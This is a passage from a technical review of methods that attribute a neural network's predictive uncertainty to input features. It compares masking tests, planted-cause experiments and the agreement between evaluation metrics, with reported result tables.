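| (2, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 and 1 | 0.25 | 1, 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.5, −0.25 |

The first two ensembles have the same diagonal, although the members agree completely in one and disagree strongly in the other. Only the off-diagonal entries differ. A positive entry for two pixels means that when a member gives one an unusually high contribution, it tends to give the other a high one too, so the disagreements reinforce each other. If the entry is negative, the other pixel's contribution tends to be low, and the disagreements partly cancel.

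A map of the diagonal alone can therefore mark two pixels as sources of uncertainty when there is none. It still shows where the members rely on different evidence, even if their outputs agree. Suppose both members in the first row are linear and both pixels have a value of 1. If we set pixel 1 to zero, the members output 0 and 1, and the variance rises from zero to 0.25. For linear members, each diagonal entry is the variance that would remain if only that pixel were present.

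An ordinary gradient would not show this, because the variance in the first example is (x₁ − x₂)²/4, and both its derivatives are zero when the pixels are equal. Bley and colleagues prove that, for networks made of linear pieces, R depends on the second derivatives of the variance when the explanation is the gradient multiplied by the input. The second derivatives measure how quickly the gradient changes, and here they are 0.5 or −0.5 whatever the pixel values are. Multiplying each by ½ and by the values of its two pixels gives the entries in the table's first row.

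A program doesn't need to store R, which would have billions of entries for a photograph. A diagonal map needs only the variance of each pixel's contribution, and a row sum is the covariance between a pixel's contribution and the member's output, provided each explanation adds up to the output. The computation therefore grows in proportion to the number of members. The method also uses no generator that could bias the result, and such bias is one of Bley and colleagues' objections to counterfactual methods.

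Antorán and colleagues applied a version of SHAP that uses the network's internal workings to their own classifier, which averages over many sets of weights. The explanations were very noisy, and they suspected that this was because the sets of weights disagreed with one another. The covariance method measures this kind of disagreement, which can otherwise look like a defect, but it can't separate real differences between ensemble members from noise in the explanation technique.

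The method can't explain the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, because the variance measures only disagreement between ensemble members. The disagreement it measures also depends on which output the user chooses to explain. Suppose the two members of one ensemble have logit gaps of −2 and 2, and those of another have gaps of 6 and 10. The variance of the gap is 4 in both ensembles, but the members of the first favour different classes, while those of the second are both almost certain of the same class. The epistemic uncertainty, measured as mutual information, is 0.33 nats in the first ensemble and 0.0008 nats in the second. An explanation of the gap's variance could therefore highlight disagreements that hardly affect the predicted probabilities.

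### Whether a pixel can lower the uncertainty

Wang and colleagues argue that contributions should never be negative, because features are always imperfect and so every relevant feature should add to the uncertainty. They list this as a property that integrated gradients lack. Path integrals and Shapley values allow negative contributions, and people who use these methods treat them as informative.

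Wang and colleagues' argument overlooks the difference between an imperfect feature and a harmful one. In the earlier example, adding the cat's face to an empty picture lowered the entropy from 0.69 to 0.19 nats. A slightly blurred face can still be the main reason the classifier is fairly certain. A non-negative map of this picture divides the remaining 0.19 nats among its pixels and can't show that the face removed 0.50 nats.

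The requirement also rules out many black reference images, because the contributions sum to a negative number when the classifier is more uncertain about the reference than about the image being explained. UA-Backprop avoids this problem because it uses no reference and divides the whole entropy among the pixels.

Even with a nearly certain reference, the two approaches can give attributions with different signs. In a two-class network whose logits are the values of its two pixels, the image (5, 4) has a logit gap of 1 and an entropy of 0.582 nats. The table compares a path integral from the reference (4, 0), which has an entropy of 0.090 nats, with UA-Backprop at the temperatures used for digits.

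| Method | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path integral, straight path | −0.164 | 0.656 | 0.492 |
| UA-Backprop | 0.229 | 0.353 | 0.582 |

Both answers have a reasonable interpretation. Pixel 1 is brighter in the image than in the reference, and the extra brightness favours the predicted class, so the path integral gives it a negative contribution. Darkening it slightly, from 5 to 4, would raise the entropy to 0.693 nats. But darkening it all the way to 0 would lower the entropy to 0.090, because the classifier would be nearly certain of the other class. Pixel 1 conflicts with the evidence for that class, and removing either would make the classifier more certain. UA-Backprop marks both, while the path integral shows which one moved the prediction away from the reference.

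Bley and colleagues offer both a diagonal map and a map of row sums. The diagonal map is never negative, and they note that it treats features as sources of uncertainty and never as inhibitors. The row sums can be negative. In the last row of the covariance table, pixel 2 gets −0.25 because the members' disagreement over it partly offsets their larger disagreement over pixel 1. Without pixel 2, the members would output 2 and 0, and the variance would rise from 0.25 to 1.

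On a CLUE or OMIG map, by contrast, a negative value marks pixels that the method darkened to make the classifier more certain. A user who wanted to remove the source of the uncertainty would look at the negative regions on a CLUE map but the positive regions on a path-integral map.

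## Masking experiments on pixel attributions

Nobody knows a pixel's true contribution to a network's predictive entropy, so researchers test attribution maps indirectly. In a masking test, they blur or replace the pixels with the highest attributions and measure how the entropy changes. If a leash in a photo makes a classifier uncertain, blurring the leash should lower the entropy more than blurring the grass behind it. The test needs no labels or retraining, so it is easy to run on many attribution methods.

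### Two curves

Perez and colleagues use two curves that both mix an image x with a blurred copy, in which each pixel is a weighted average of the pixels around it.

The entropy information curve starts from the blurred copy and restores the original pixels, beginning with those that lower the entropy most according to the map. If xⁱ is the image after i steps, the height of the curve is the average over test images of

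H(xⁱ) / H(x_blurred)

The curve plots the ratio against the information content of the partly restored image, which is approximated by measures such as compressed file size. With a good map, the curve falls early. The score is the area above the curve, which is 0.5 if the ratio falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 and close to 1 if it drops almost immediately.

The uncertainty reduction curve starts from the original image and blurs pixels, beginning with those that raise the entropy most according to the map. With xʳ now the image after r blurring steps, the height after i steps is the average over test images of

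max over r ≤ i of [1 − H(xʳ)/H(x)]

After each blurring step, the curve shows the largest proportional fall so far from the original image's entropy, or zero if entropy hasn't fallen. For example, if the original entropy is 0.60 nats and three steps change it to 0.66, 0.45 and 0.63, the proportional falls are −0.10, 0.25 and −0.05, so the curve reads 0, 0.25 and 0.25. Because the curve can't decrease, it doesn't show that the classifier ended up less certain than it started. The measure is also a ratio, so a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 nats counts as much as one from 0.60 to 0.30.

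### The 2022 comparison

Perez and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small greyscale pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and photographs of faces (CelebA). For the faces, they trained three classifiers, one each for smiles, arched eyebrows and bags under the eyes. The first table shows the area over the entropy information curve for five of the methods; a larger area is better.

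| Method | Digits | Clothing | Smiles | Eyebrows | Eye bags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative path | 0.999 | 0.920 | 0.737 | 0.429 | 0.433 |
| Integrated gradients, counterfactual reference | 0.999 | 0.909 | 0.600 | 0.396 | 0.325 |
| Integrated gradients, black and white references | 0.999 | 0.901 | 0.584 | 0.422 | 0.361 |
| Integrated gradients, plain reference | 0.998 | 0.759 | 0.354 | 0.155 | 0.143 |
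| CLUE | 0.969 | 0.659 | 0.349 | 0.177 | 0.135 |

The digits hardly distinguish the methods. All 19 variants in the full comparison scored between 0.952 and 0.999, probably because most digits are easy to classify once a few strokes are sharp. The generative path had its clearest lead on smiles, where the runner-up, XRAI with black and white references, scored 0.637. XRAI ranks whole segments of the image instead of single pixels. On eyebrows, the generative path barely beat ordinary integrated gradients with black and white references.

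The second table shows the uncertainty reduction at the 5% point of the curve.

| Method | Digits | Clothing | Smiles | Eyebrows | Eye bags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative path | 0.866 | 0.386 | 0.318 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Integrated gradients, counterfactual reference | 0.872 | 0.431 | 0.176 | 0.213 | 0.153 |
| Integrated gradients, black and white references | 0.631 | 0.217 | 0.149 | 0.209 | 0.146 |
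| Integrated gradients, plain reference | 0.508 | 0.196 | 0.076 | 0.097 | 0.117 |
| CLUE | 0.289 | 0.076 | 0.028 | 0.043 | 0.007 |

On digits, integrated gradients with a counterfactual reference did as well as the generative path. Their scores differed by 0.006, which is too small to matter, since lengthening the autoencoder's code from 16 to 128 numbers raised the generative path's score from 0.846 to 0.879 in a separate check. On clothing, the simpler method, integrated gradients, did better.

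The two methods use the same kind of reference and differ only in the path, so we can separate the effect of the reference from that of the path. On digits, replacing the plain reference with a counterfactual raised the score by 0.364, and the generative path added nothing. On smiles, the counterfactual added 0.100 and the path another 0.142. Perez and colleagues explain that a greyscale image and its counterfactual are so similar that even a straight path between them stays realistic, whereas blending two faces produces unrealistic pictures. But the path added only 0.030 on eyebrows and 0.020 on eye bags, which also come from photographs of faces, so the evidence for the generative path comes mainly from one of the five tasks.

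### UA-Backprop

Wang and colleagues adapted the uncertainty reduction curve to test UA-Backprop, which passes uncertainty back through the classes and logits. They used ensembles of five networks, with small networks for MNIST and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and the larger ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They tested the 500 images with the highest epistemic uncertainty in each dataset (100 for MNIST). For each image, they blurred up to 5% of the pixels and measured the largest proportional fall in epistemic uncertainty. The table shows the median of these falls.

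| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UA-Backprop | 0.850 | 0.758 | 0.848 | 0.302 |
| FullGrad | 0.869 | 0.709 | 0.772 | 0.274 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.725 | 0.773 | 0.827 | 0.270 |
| Blur integrated gradients | 0.515 | 0.896 | 0.971 | 0.318 |
| CLUE | 0.874 | 0.352 | 0.628 | 0.148 |

UA-Backprop had the highest score averaged over all four datasets and the 2% and 5% limits, 0.607, followed by blur integrated gradients at 0.581. It wasn't the best method on any dataset at the 5% limit, but it never did badly. FullGrad did better than UA-Backprop on MNIST, and integrated gradients did better on SVHN, although Wang and colleagues write that UA-Backprop consistently outperforms both.

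In a control experiment, blurring 2% of the pixels in random order reduced the uncertainty by only 0.023 on MNIST and 0.011 on SVHN, compared with 0.648 and 0.625 for UA-Backprop. So the maps contain information about where the uncertainty comes from. A stricter control would blur random patches, because blurring a connected region can erase a whole feature, while blurring scattered pixels usually can't.

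UA-Backprop needs another method to relate pixels to logits. Replacing FullGrad in this role with the gradient multiplied by the input changed the 2% score from 0.648 to 0.673 on MNIST and from 0.625 to 0.549 on SVHN. These changes are as large as many of the gaps between competing methods. Wang and colleagues also applied UA-Backprop to the predictive entropy of a single network and got 2% scores of 0.425 on MNIST and 0.506 on CIFAR-10. Both are well below the ensemble's scores for epistemic uncertainty, so the main results may not hold for a user who has only one network and its entropy.

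### OMIG and the covariance method

The OMIG paper uses a different test, which adds a rescaled copy of the map to the image and measures the change in entropy. The test covered MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, ten categories of Caltech-256 and the thousand-class ImageNet-V2. OMIG lowered the entropy most consistently, but for small changes the plain gradient of the class score did about as well on ImageNet-V2 and better on Caltech-256. The result is weak evidence for OMIG because OMIG builds its map by stepping towards lower entropy, so adding the map to the image largely repeats that process.

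Their masking test is more independent. They blacked out up to 200 patches of 8 × 8 pixels in ImageNet-V2 photographs and tracked the predicted probability of the correct class. The area under the resulting curve, where lower is better, was 21.7 for OMIG, 23.1 for the next-best method and 29.3 for integrated gradients. But the test measured class probability instead of entropy, and it included only the 175 of 300 photographs that the network had classified correctly. It shows that OMIG finds regions that matter to the classification, but not that it finds the regions that make the network uncertain.

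Bley and colleagues ran the equivalent test for the covariance method on seven regression datasets, mostly tables of measurements, using ensembles of ten networks. They removed features in order of their contribution to the variance of the predictions, replacing each with a value drawn from an estimate of its distribution given the remaining features. The table shows the average area under the resulting curve for the 100 most uncertain test examples in each dataset, where lower is better.

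| Method | Separately trained networks | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance of relevance maps, diagonal | 0.269 | 0.354 |
| Covariance of relevance maps, row sums | 0.284 | 0.382 |
| Relevance propagation applied to the variance | 0.288 | 0.398 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.303 | 0.438 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.333 | 0.422 |
| Plain gradient | 0.482 | 0.510 |

The covariance method does slightly better than ordinary relevance propagation in both kinds of ensemble. Sampled Shapley values did better on one dataset, with 0.357 against 0.375 for the diagonal. These results don't involve images or entropy. Schiller and colleagues do apply a blurring test to covariance maps of digits, but they warn against judging maps by such scores alone.

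### Larger images and newer networks

Recent masking tests on larger images mostly measure something other than predictive entropy. In *Visualizing Uncertainty*, Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) trained networks on datasets that included brain scans and 320 × 320 pixel photographs. The networks output an amount of evidence eₖ for each of K classes. If S = Σ(eₖ + 1), the belief in class k is eₖ/S, and the vacuity, which measures lack of evidence, is K/S. With ten classes, the vacuity is 1 when a network has no evidence and 0.1 when it has 90 units in total.

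Jeong and colleagues expected that removing the pixels with the highest vacuity would raise the network's belief in its prediction. On CIFAR-10, with maps based on FullGrad, removing these pixels first instead lowered the belief by an average of 0.40. As they predicted, removing the pixels with the lowest vacuity first lowered it more, by 0.49.

The design of Jeong and colleagues' experiment also makes its result hard to interpret as a test of uncertainty maps. The vacuity map is one minus a weighted sum of the class maps, so it ranks pixels roughly from least to most relevant to the favoured classes. This ranking would pass the test if the class maps were good, whether or not it located any uncertainty. The experiment also used only the correctly classified images with the highest belief, up to 200 per class, and these images have the least uncertainty to explain.

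*MambaLIFT* (2026) tests attribution maps for the class predictions of VMamba, a newer type of image network, on 1,000 images. It compares removing the highest-ranked pixels first with removing the lowest-ranked first, so that damage common to both orders partly cancels. It runs the test with the removed pixels replaced by the average colour, then again with a blurred image, because the results can depend on the replacement. Tests of entropy maps could adopt both precautions.

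### When blurring raises the entropy

Blurring part of an image removes information, which may make the classifier less certain. Wang and colleagues expected blurring to raise the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, so they tested only epistemic maps. They also note that the aleatoric part is often much larger than the epistemic part and makes up most of the total. The same concern therefore applies to the tests by Perez and colleagues, which use total entropy. A map could correctly mark the source of the uncertainty and still get a low score because blurring that region added more uncertainty than it removed.

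Suppose missing ink leaves a black gap (value 0) in a white stroke (value 1), and blurring replaces each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's along the stroke. If the gap is one pixel wide, its value rises to 0.5, which partly closes the gap and may lower the entropy. If the gap is three pixels wide, the middle pixel stays at 0 and the other two rise only to 0.25. A map that marks the wider gap may be just as accurate, but it scores lower because blurring can't fill in the missing ink.

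Conflicting evidence causes a different problem. In the earlier example, the evidence from a cat's face and its leash cancels out. Blurring only the leash lowers the entropy from 0.69 to 0.19 nats, a reduction of 72%. If a map instead gives both regions equal weight and the program blurs them at the same rate, the classifier stays evenly split throughout and the reduction is 0%. The test therefore favours maps that give more weight to one side of a conflict.

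The score doesn't depend on which class the classifier favors. Blurring the cat's face would also lower the entropy by 72%, by making the classifier confident that the cat is a dog.

Masked images may also be so unlike the training data that we can learn little about the original image from the classifier's response. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) deleted or blurred randomly chosen pixels in photographs. In its examples, this changed the predictions of both convolutional networks and vision transformers, another common type of image network, even though most of the content was still visible. It also found that the usual masking curves often failed to distinguish attribution methods. These findings concern predicted classes, but entropy is calculated from the same outputs, so they may apply to it too.

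One remedy is to retrain the classifier on masked images so that they are no longer unfamiliar. Perez and colleagues avoided this because they wanted to compare many methods and datasets. Retraining also produces a different classifier, whose uncertainty may have different sources. For tables, drawing replacement values from an estimated distribution, as Bley and colleagues did, is a compromise that takes less computation. Drawing realistic values for a region of a photograph, however, requires an image generator, which introduces its own errors.

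Even with realistic replacements, the program computes the map only once, for the original image, and keeps using it as the image changes. Bley and colleagues suggest that this explains why their diagonal maps did better than row sums. Interactions between features are valid only near the original input and become unreliable as the test removes more features. If they are right, the test can penalise a map for including information that was correct for the image it explained.

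### The choice of blur width

The blur width is the standard deviation of the weights used to average neighbouring pixels. A narrow blur may leave a misleading feature intact, while a wide one may produce an unfamiliar image. For each classification task, Perez and colleagues chose the smallest width that maximised the entropy of fully blurred images. These images are a natural starting point for the entropy information curve because no other blur width makes the classifier more uncertain. A much wider blur lowered the uncertainty reduction scores of all the methods they compared, so they describe their published numbers as the best measured performance.

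Wang and colleagues instead searched for the blur width that gave the lowest uncertainty for each image, trying values from 0 to 20 in steps of 0.2. They argue that a single width would be unfair because different images need different amounts of blurring. But taking the best of about a hundred widths can only raise the measured reduction in uncertainty. Random maps scored near zero, which suggests that the search alone doesn't create large reductions, though it may still help some methods more than others.

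The same methods scored very differently in the two tests. At 5% on MNIST, CLUE scored 0.289 in the first test, far behind ordinary integrated gradients with a plain reference, and 0.874 in the second, well ahead of them. Blur width may be one reason, but the tests also used different networks, images, kinds of uncertainty and versions of CLUE. Whatever the cause, the reversal shows that a ranking from one masking test may not hold in another.

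### Methods that resemble the test

A method may also score well because it resembles the test. Blur integrated gradients, for example, follow a path from a blurred image to the original, so they measure how blurring changes the uncertainty. The test by Wang and colleagues also blurs the image, using widths chosen to lower uncertainty, and this method was best there on all three colour datasets at 5%. In the test by Perez and colleagues, it scored only 0.102 on digits and 0.015 on smiles. The resemblance may therefore help only with the right kind of blurring.

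The counterfactual references of Perez and colleagues raise a related concern, because both the search for a reference and the test reward certainty. If the search exploits a quirk of the classifier, blurring the pixels that affect the quirk may lower the entropy without removing anything ambiguous. CLUE also searches for low entropy but scores poorly on the same test, which counts against the simplest version of this objection, since such a search is evidently not enough to score well. As with adversarial changes, testing on a separately trained classifier would be a stronger check.

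These curves use only the order in which a map ranks the pixels, so they can't test the sizes of the attributions, whatever blur or classifier is used. Suppose one map attributes 0.30 nats to a leash and 0.29 to a hand, and another attributes 0.58 to the leash and 0.01 to the hand. If both maps rank every pixel in the same order, they get the same score.

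## Experiments with a planted cause, and whether the tests agree

Masking tests start from a finished map and check whether the pixels it ranks highly matter. In another kind of experiment, the researcher puts noise or an unusual value into a chosen feature, then checks whether the map highlights it. If that feature is what makes the prediction uncertain, we know what the map should highlight before we calculate it.

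### Unfamiliar values in a known feature

Brown and Talbert (2022), in *Using Explainable AI to Measure Feature Contribution to Uncertainty*, applied standard attribution methods to the epistemic uncertainty of neural networks. In one test, described by Schiller and colleagues, Brown and Talbert trained a model on artificial data with two features, each confined to a fixed range. They then tested it on examples with a feature outside its range and counted how often that feature had the highest attribution. When one of the two features is out of range, a random attribution is right half the time, so only a success rate well above 50% is evidence that a method works.

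Watson and colleagues ran a similar test on predictive entropy, using four standard two-class datasets, including breast cancer and diabetes data. They trained a model made of 50 decision trees on 80% of each dataset and added a little Gaussian noise to one randomly chosen feature in the other 20%. The altered values rarely fell outside the range seen in training, but the altered features still received large attributions. Watson and colleagues present this result in plots and don't report how often the altered feature received the largest attribution.

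In these experiments, large negative attributions also count as successes. This is reasonable, because an unusual value can make a classifier more certain. In the earlier two-pixel example, raising pixel 1 of the image (2, 2) to 6 lowers the entropy from 0.69 to 0.09 nats. A test that counted only positive attributions as successes would penalise a map for correctly attributing this decrease to pixel 1.

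### Noise with a known source

A researcher can also plant the cause in the training data by making the outcome noisier for some values of a feature. The model can then learn where the uncertainty comes from.

Watson and colleagues used the ten-feature data on which they had tested their intervals, where five features set the variance of the outcome. They deleted random values and ranked the features by the size of their attributions. With half of the values missing, the AUROC for ranking relevant features above irrelevant ones was 0.682. That corresponds to ordering about 17 of the 25 pairs of one relevant and one irrelevant feature correctly, compared with 12.5 expected from a random ranking. The model they explained here predicts the logarithm of the variance. For a normally distributed outcome, this is twice the entropy minus a constant, so explaining either one ranks the features in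 the same order.

The most extensive experiments with planted noise date from 2025. Iversen, Witzke and colleagues, in *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, used networks that predict a number instead of a class. They gave each network a second output, so that it predicts both a mean μ and a variance σ² for the outcome y. Training minimises the average of

log σ² + (y − μ)²/σ²

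For a given squared error, this loss is smallest when σ² equals that error, so the network learns to predict a high variance where its errors tend to be large. Any ordinary attribution method can then explain the variance output.

Iversen and colleagues created artificial data with 75 features. Seventy determined the mean of the outcome, and the other five determined the standard deviation of the noise, through either their sum or a more complex formula with squares and products. They also added five such noise features to real datasets, including one on red wine with 11 features and one called Ailerons with 40. The table shows rank accuracy, the share of the five noise features that ranked in a map's top five, averaged over test examples. The first three rows explain the network's variance output. The last row gives the expected score of a random ranking.

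| Method | Wine, simple | Wine, complex | Ailerons, simple | Ailerons, complex | Artificial, simple | Artificial, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values (SHAP) | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| InfoSHAP | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
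| CLUE | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Random ranking | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

SHAP did best in every case except Ailerons with complex noise, where InfoSHAP matched it. Iversen and colleagues ran InfoSHAP on decision trees and the other methods on neural networks, so the comparison with InfoSHAP is between models as well as explanations. To make the complex noise learnable on the real datasets, they copied every training example 50 times with fresh noise, so the simple and complex columns also differ in the amount of data.

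CLUE was no better than chance on average on the artificial data, but it did much better on the most uncertain examples. When Iversen and colleagues averaged the attributions over the 200 most uncertain examples, CLUE's top five contained 85% of the noise features. For random examples and for the least uncertain ones, the share was at most 5%. CLUE looks for changes that would lower the uncertainty, and there is little to lower when the model is already fairly certain.

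A method can also have high rank accuracy while spreading much of its attribution over irrelevant features. On the artificial data with complex noise, SHAP's top five features included 70% of the noise features, but the noise features received only 44% of the total attribution. The other 56% went to features that had no influence on the noise.

For images, Iversen and colleagues made 500,000 pictures, each containing two handwritten digits in different corners. The white digit set the mean of the label and the grey digit set its standard deviation. A white 7 and a grey 2, for example, produce labels that mostly fall between 3 and 11. A good map of the variance should mark the grey digit and not the white one. Relevance propagation did this best. InfoSHAP and CLUE gave more of their attribution to the white digit, and integrated gradients marked both digits about equally.

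That last result is a reason for caution about entropy maps, because the method of Perez and colleagues builds on integrated gradients. Iversen and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients tend to pick out individual pixels instead of the patterns behind a prediction. However, they didn't test a counterfactual reference or a path of realistic images. Their network also computed the mean and the variance in separate branches, which may make the two easier to tell apart than in an ordinary classifier.

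All these experiments explain variance, which doesn't change in proportion to entropy. If the standard deviation of a normally distributed outcome doubles from 1 to 2 and then again to 4, the variance rises by 3 and then by 12, while the entropy rises by 0.69 nats each time. Iversen and colleagues note that their approach could explain entropy in a two-class classifier, but they didn't try this.

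### Eight metrics for one method

Schiller and colleagues asked in March 2026 whether different tests of an uncertainty map agree. They used the covariance method of Bley and colleagues, which explains each ensemble member's output and takes the variance of each feature's contribution across members. For classifiers, this method explains the variance of the predicted class's probability rather than the entropy, so it leaves out aleatoric uncertainty.

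They compared two kinds of ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout and Monte Carlo dropconnect, which switches off random weights instead of units. They used two datasets, MNIST and Wine Quality, which has 11 features and a numerical rating to predict. They split each dataset into five folds, trained on four at a time and evaluated 100 random examples from the remaining one.

The covariance method assumes that explanations are computed without random sampling. Schiller and colleagues deliberately included two methods that violate this assumption, sampled Shapley values and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on random variants of the input. A useful metric should score both poorly. The table shows all eight metrics for Wine Quality with dropout.

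| Metric | Better | Relevance propagation | Integrated gradients | Input × gradient | Sampled Shapley | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Lower | 1.72 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 2.36 |
| Repeatability (cosine) | Higher | 0.976 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.964 | 0.947 |
| Repeatability (rank) | Higher | 0.961 | 0.967 | 0.966 | 0.005 | 0.128 |
| Masking | Lower | 1.115 | 1.119 | 1.124 | 1.219 | 1.209 |
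| Input stability | Lower | 24.1 | 25.9 | 26.2 | 4.5 | 510.4 |
| Rank improvement | Higher | 0.715 | 0.719 | 0.719 | −0.498 | −2.012 |
| Propagation (cosine) | Higher | 0.873 | 0.916 | 0.711 | 0.626 | 0.682 |
| Propagation (rank) | Higher | 0.875 | 0.899 | 0.689 | 0.041 | 0.156 |

Complexity is the entropy of the map after its values are rescaled to sum to 1. With 11 features, the maximum is log 11, or 2.40. The maps from sampled Shapley values are almost uniform, spreading the uncertainty over the equivalent of 10.8 features, compared with about 5.5 for integrated gradients. This is probably because the covariance method counts random sampling errors, which affect every feature, as disagreement between members.

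The two unsuitable methods scored only slightly worse than the others on the masking test, which here tracks the variance. Schiller and colleagues consider this a weakness of the test, since other metrics separated the two groups clearly.

### Planted changes in wine and digits

Rank improvement is the planted-cause test. On Wine Quality, Schiller and colleagues moved one feature at a time to four standard deviations above its average and compared its place in the map before and after. If its rank changes from r to r′, the score is

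(r − r′)/r

A feature that rises from tenth place to fifth scores 0.5. The best possible average over all 11 features is 0.725, because a feature that already ranks first can't rise. The worst is −2.02, which would mean the altered feature always ended last. The scores of about 0.72 for relevance propagation and the two gradient methods are almost perfect, while LIME moved the altered feature to last place nearly every time. Sampled Shapley values scored −0.50, close to the −0.65 that random rankings would give.

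In the MNIST test, the colours of 25 small patches in each image were inverted. The table shows the rank improvement and masking scores. GradientSHAP, which replaced the two slower methods, averages gradients between the image and randomly chosen references.

| Metric and ensemble | Relevance propagation | Integrated gradients | Input × gradient | GradientSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank improvement, dropout | −0.406 | −0.339 | −0.326 | −0.144 |
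| Rank improvement, dropconnect | −0.440 | −0.327 | −0.323 | −0.170 |
| Masking, dropout | 0.748 | 0.749 | 0.748 | 0.745 |
| Masking, dropconnect | 0.512 | 0.503 | 0.504 | 0.490 |

Every method has a negative rank improvement, which Schiller and colleagues interpret to mean that the altered patches became less important. They do not determine whether the maps are poor or the metric is unsuited to images, but they suspect that inverting the patches was a bad way to alter them.

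The formula accounts for some of the problem, because a fall in rank lowers the score more than the reverse move raises it. A patch that falls from fifth place to tenth scores −1, but one that rises from tenth to fifth scores only 0.5. If both happen, the average score is −0.25 although the average rank hasn't changed. The negative scores on MNIST therefore don't prove that most of the altered patches fell.

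The way these methods treat zeros may also explain why wine and digits gave opposite results. Multiplying the input by the gradient gives a contribution of zero wherever the input is zero. If black pixels have the value 0, inverting part of a white stroke makes its contribution zero for every ensemble member, so the variance of that contribution is also zero. The patch must then get the lowest possible value on the map, however strange the broken stroke looks. On Wine Quality, moving a feature far from its average has the opposite effect. If the features have an average of 0 and the members are linear, raising a value from 1 to 4 standard deviations multiplies the variance of its contribution by 16.

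### How far the metrics agree

Schiller and colleagues checked whether examples that score well on a metric with one attribution method, such as integrated gradients, also score well with another, such as relevance propagation. For masking, the average rank correlation between methods was 0.82 on Wine Quality but only 0.04 on MNIST.

The high figure may arise because removing features reduces the variance more easily for some wines than for others, whatever order they are removed in, so it doesn't show that the methods mark the same features. The low figure is more informative when combined with a measure of how consistently the metric ranks the attribution methods from one example to the next. For masking, this consistency was 0.85 on Wine Quality but 0.26 on MNIST, so comparisons based on different small sets of digits could easily rank different methods first.

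Schiller and colleagues don't regard low agreement between methods as a failure in itself, because different methods may capture different aspects of a model. But they doubt the masking test on MNIST, where the standard deviation of the scores was larger than their mean. They point out that a small change can look relatively large when the ensemble's variance is already low, and that removing features can create new uncertainty. The choice of ensemble affected the masking scores far more than the choice of attribution method. Changing from dropout to dropconnect lowered the scores by about 0.24, while the four attribution methods differed by at most 0.022 within either ensemble.

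The propagation metric, which Schiller and colleagues introduced, asks how uncertainty should reach the map if we know how the ensemble works. Dropout sets each hidden activation aⱼ to zero with probability p. If eᵢ is feature i's contribution to the output, a linear approximation to the variance of that contribution is

uᵢ ≈ p(1 − p) Σⱼ aⱼ² (∂eᵢ/∂aⱼ)²

The metric compares these values with the map from the actual ensemble. With dropconnect on Wine Quality, the cosine similarity was about 0.99 for relevance propagation and both gradient methods. With dropout on MNIST, it ranged from 0.95 for relevance propagation down to 0.08 for input times gradient. A low value could result from a poor map or a poor approximation. Schiller and colleagues note that large activations can make the linear formula unreliable. They also note that they applied dropconnect only to the final layer, where the formula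 has less to approximate.

Rank improvement and the propagation metric are both meant to show whether uncertainty reaches the right features, but they were nearly uncorrelated across examples. The correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.09 on Wine Quality and were also close to zero on MNIST. Schiller and colleagues conclude that the metrics are complementary, since rank improvement tests prior beliefs about the cause and the propagation metric tests the mechanics of the ensemble.

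The scores would also look unrelated if one of the metrics were mostly noise. On MNIST, rank improvement ordered the attribution methods with a consistency of just 0.03 across examples, so it may carry little information there. On Wine Quality, the best methods scored so close to the maximum that they left little variation for another metric to match.

Schiller and colleagues present the experiments as an illustration of their framework, not as general conclusions about methods. They used only two datasets and one approach to attribution, and didn't systematically vary settings such as the size of the planted change. They also call for user studies to check whether these metrics match what people find useful.

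### Stability across seeds and similar inputs

If two runs on the same image give different maps, at least one map is misleading. Schiller and colleagues repeated the calculation with different random seeds and compared the maps. On Wine Quality, relevance propagation and the gradient methods had rank correlations of at least 0.96 between runs, for both kinds of ensemble. Sampled Shapley values had correlations of about 0.01, so they ranked the features in an essentially random order each time.

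Cosine similarity barely showed this, giving sampled Shapley values 0.96. Any two nearly uniform maps have a high cosine similarity. The maps (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, but their rank correlation is −0.5.

On MNIST, all the methods had rank correlations that rounded to 1.000. Schiller and colleagues are unsure whether the maps are that stable or the measure is too insensitive for images. Many pixels in a digit image are background, and if these get zero attribution in every run, they agree automatically. The test also repeats only the random sampling and the explanation, so a network retrained from scratch could still give a different map.

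A map should also change little when the input changes little. A common measure is the local Lipschitz estimate, the largest change in the map φ relative to the change in the input among nearby inputs x′:

L(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Iversen and colleagues calculated this for 200 test examples per dataset. SHAP and integrated gradients generally gave the most stable explanations of the variance output, though the order varied by dataset. SHAP's good result is compatible with the poor repeatability of sampled Shapley values in the other study. Iversen and colleagues explained one output directly, whereas the covariance method measures differences between many explanations, and those differences can be mostly sampling error.

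Schiller and colleagues' input stability metric instead compares relative changes. Sampled Shapley values got the best score on Wine Quality despite their random rankings. The metric divides by a feature's original attribution, so it becomes very large when that attribution is close to zero, which rarely happens in a nearly uniform map. Schiller and colleagues found that a few extreme examples dominated the averages, and they advise against using the mean.

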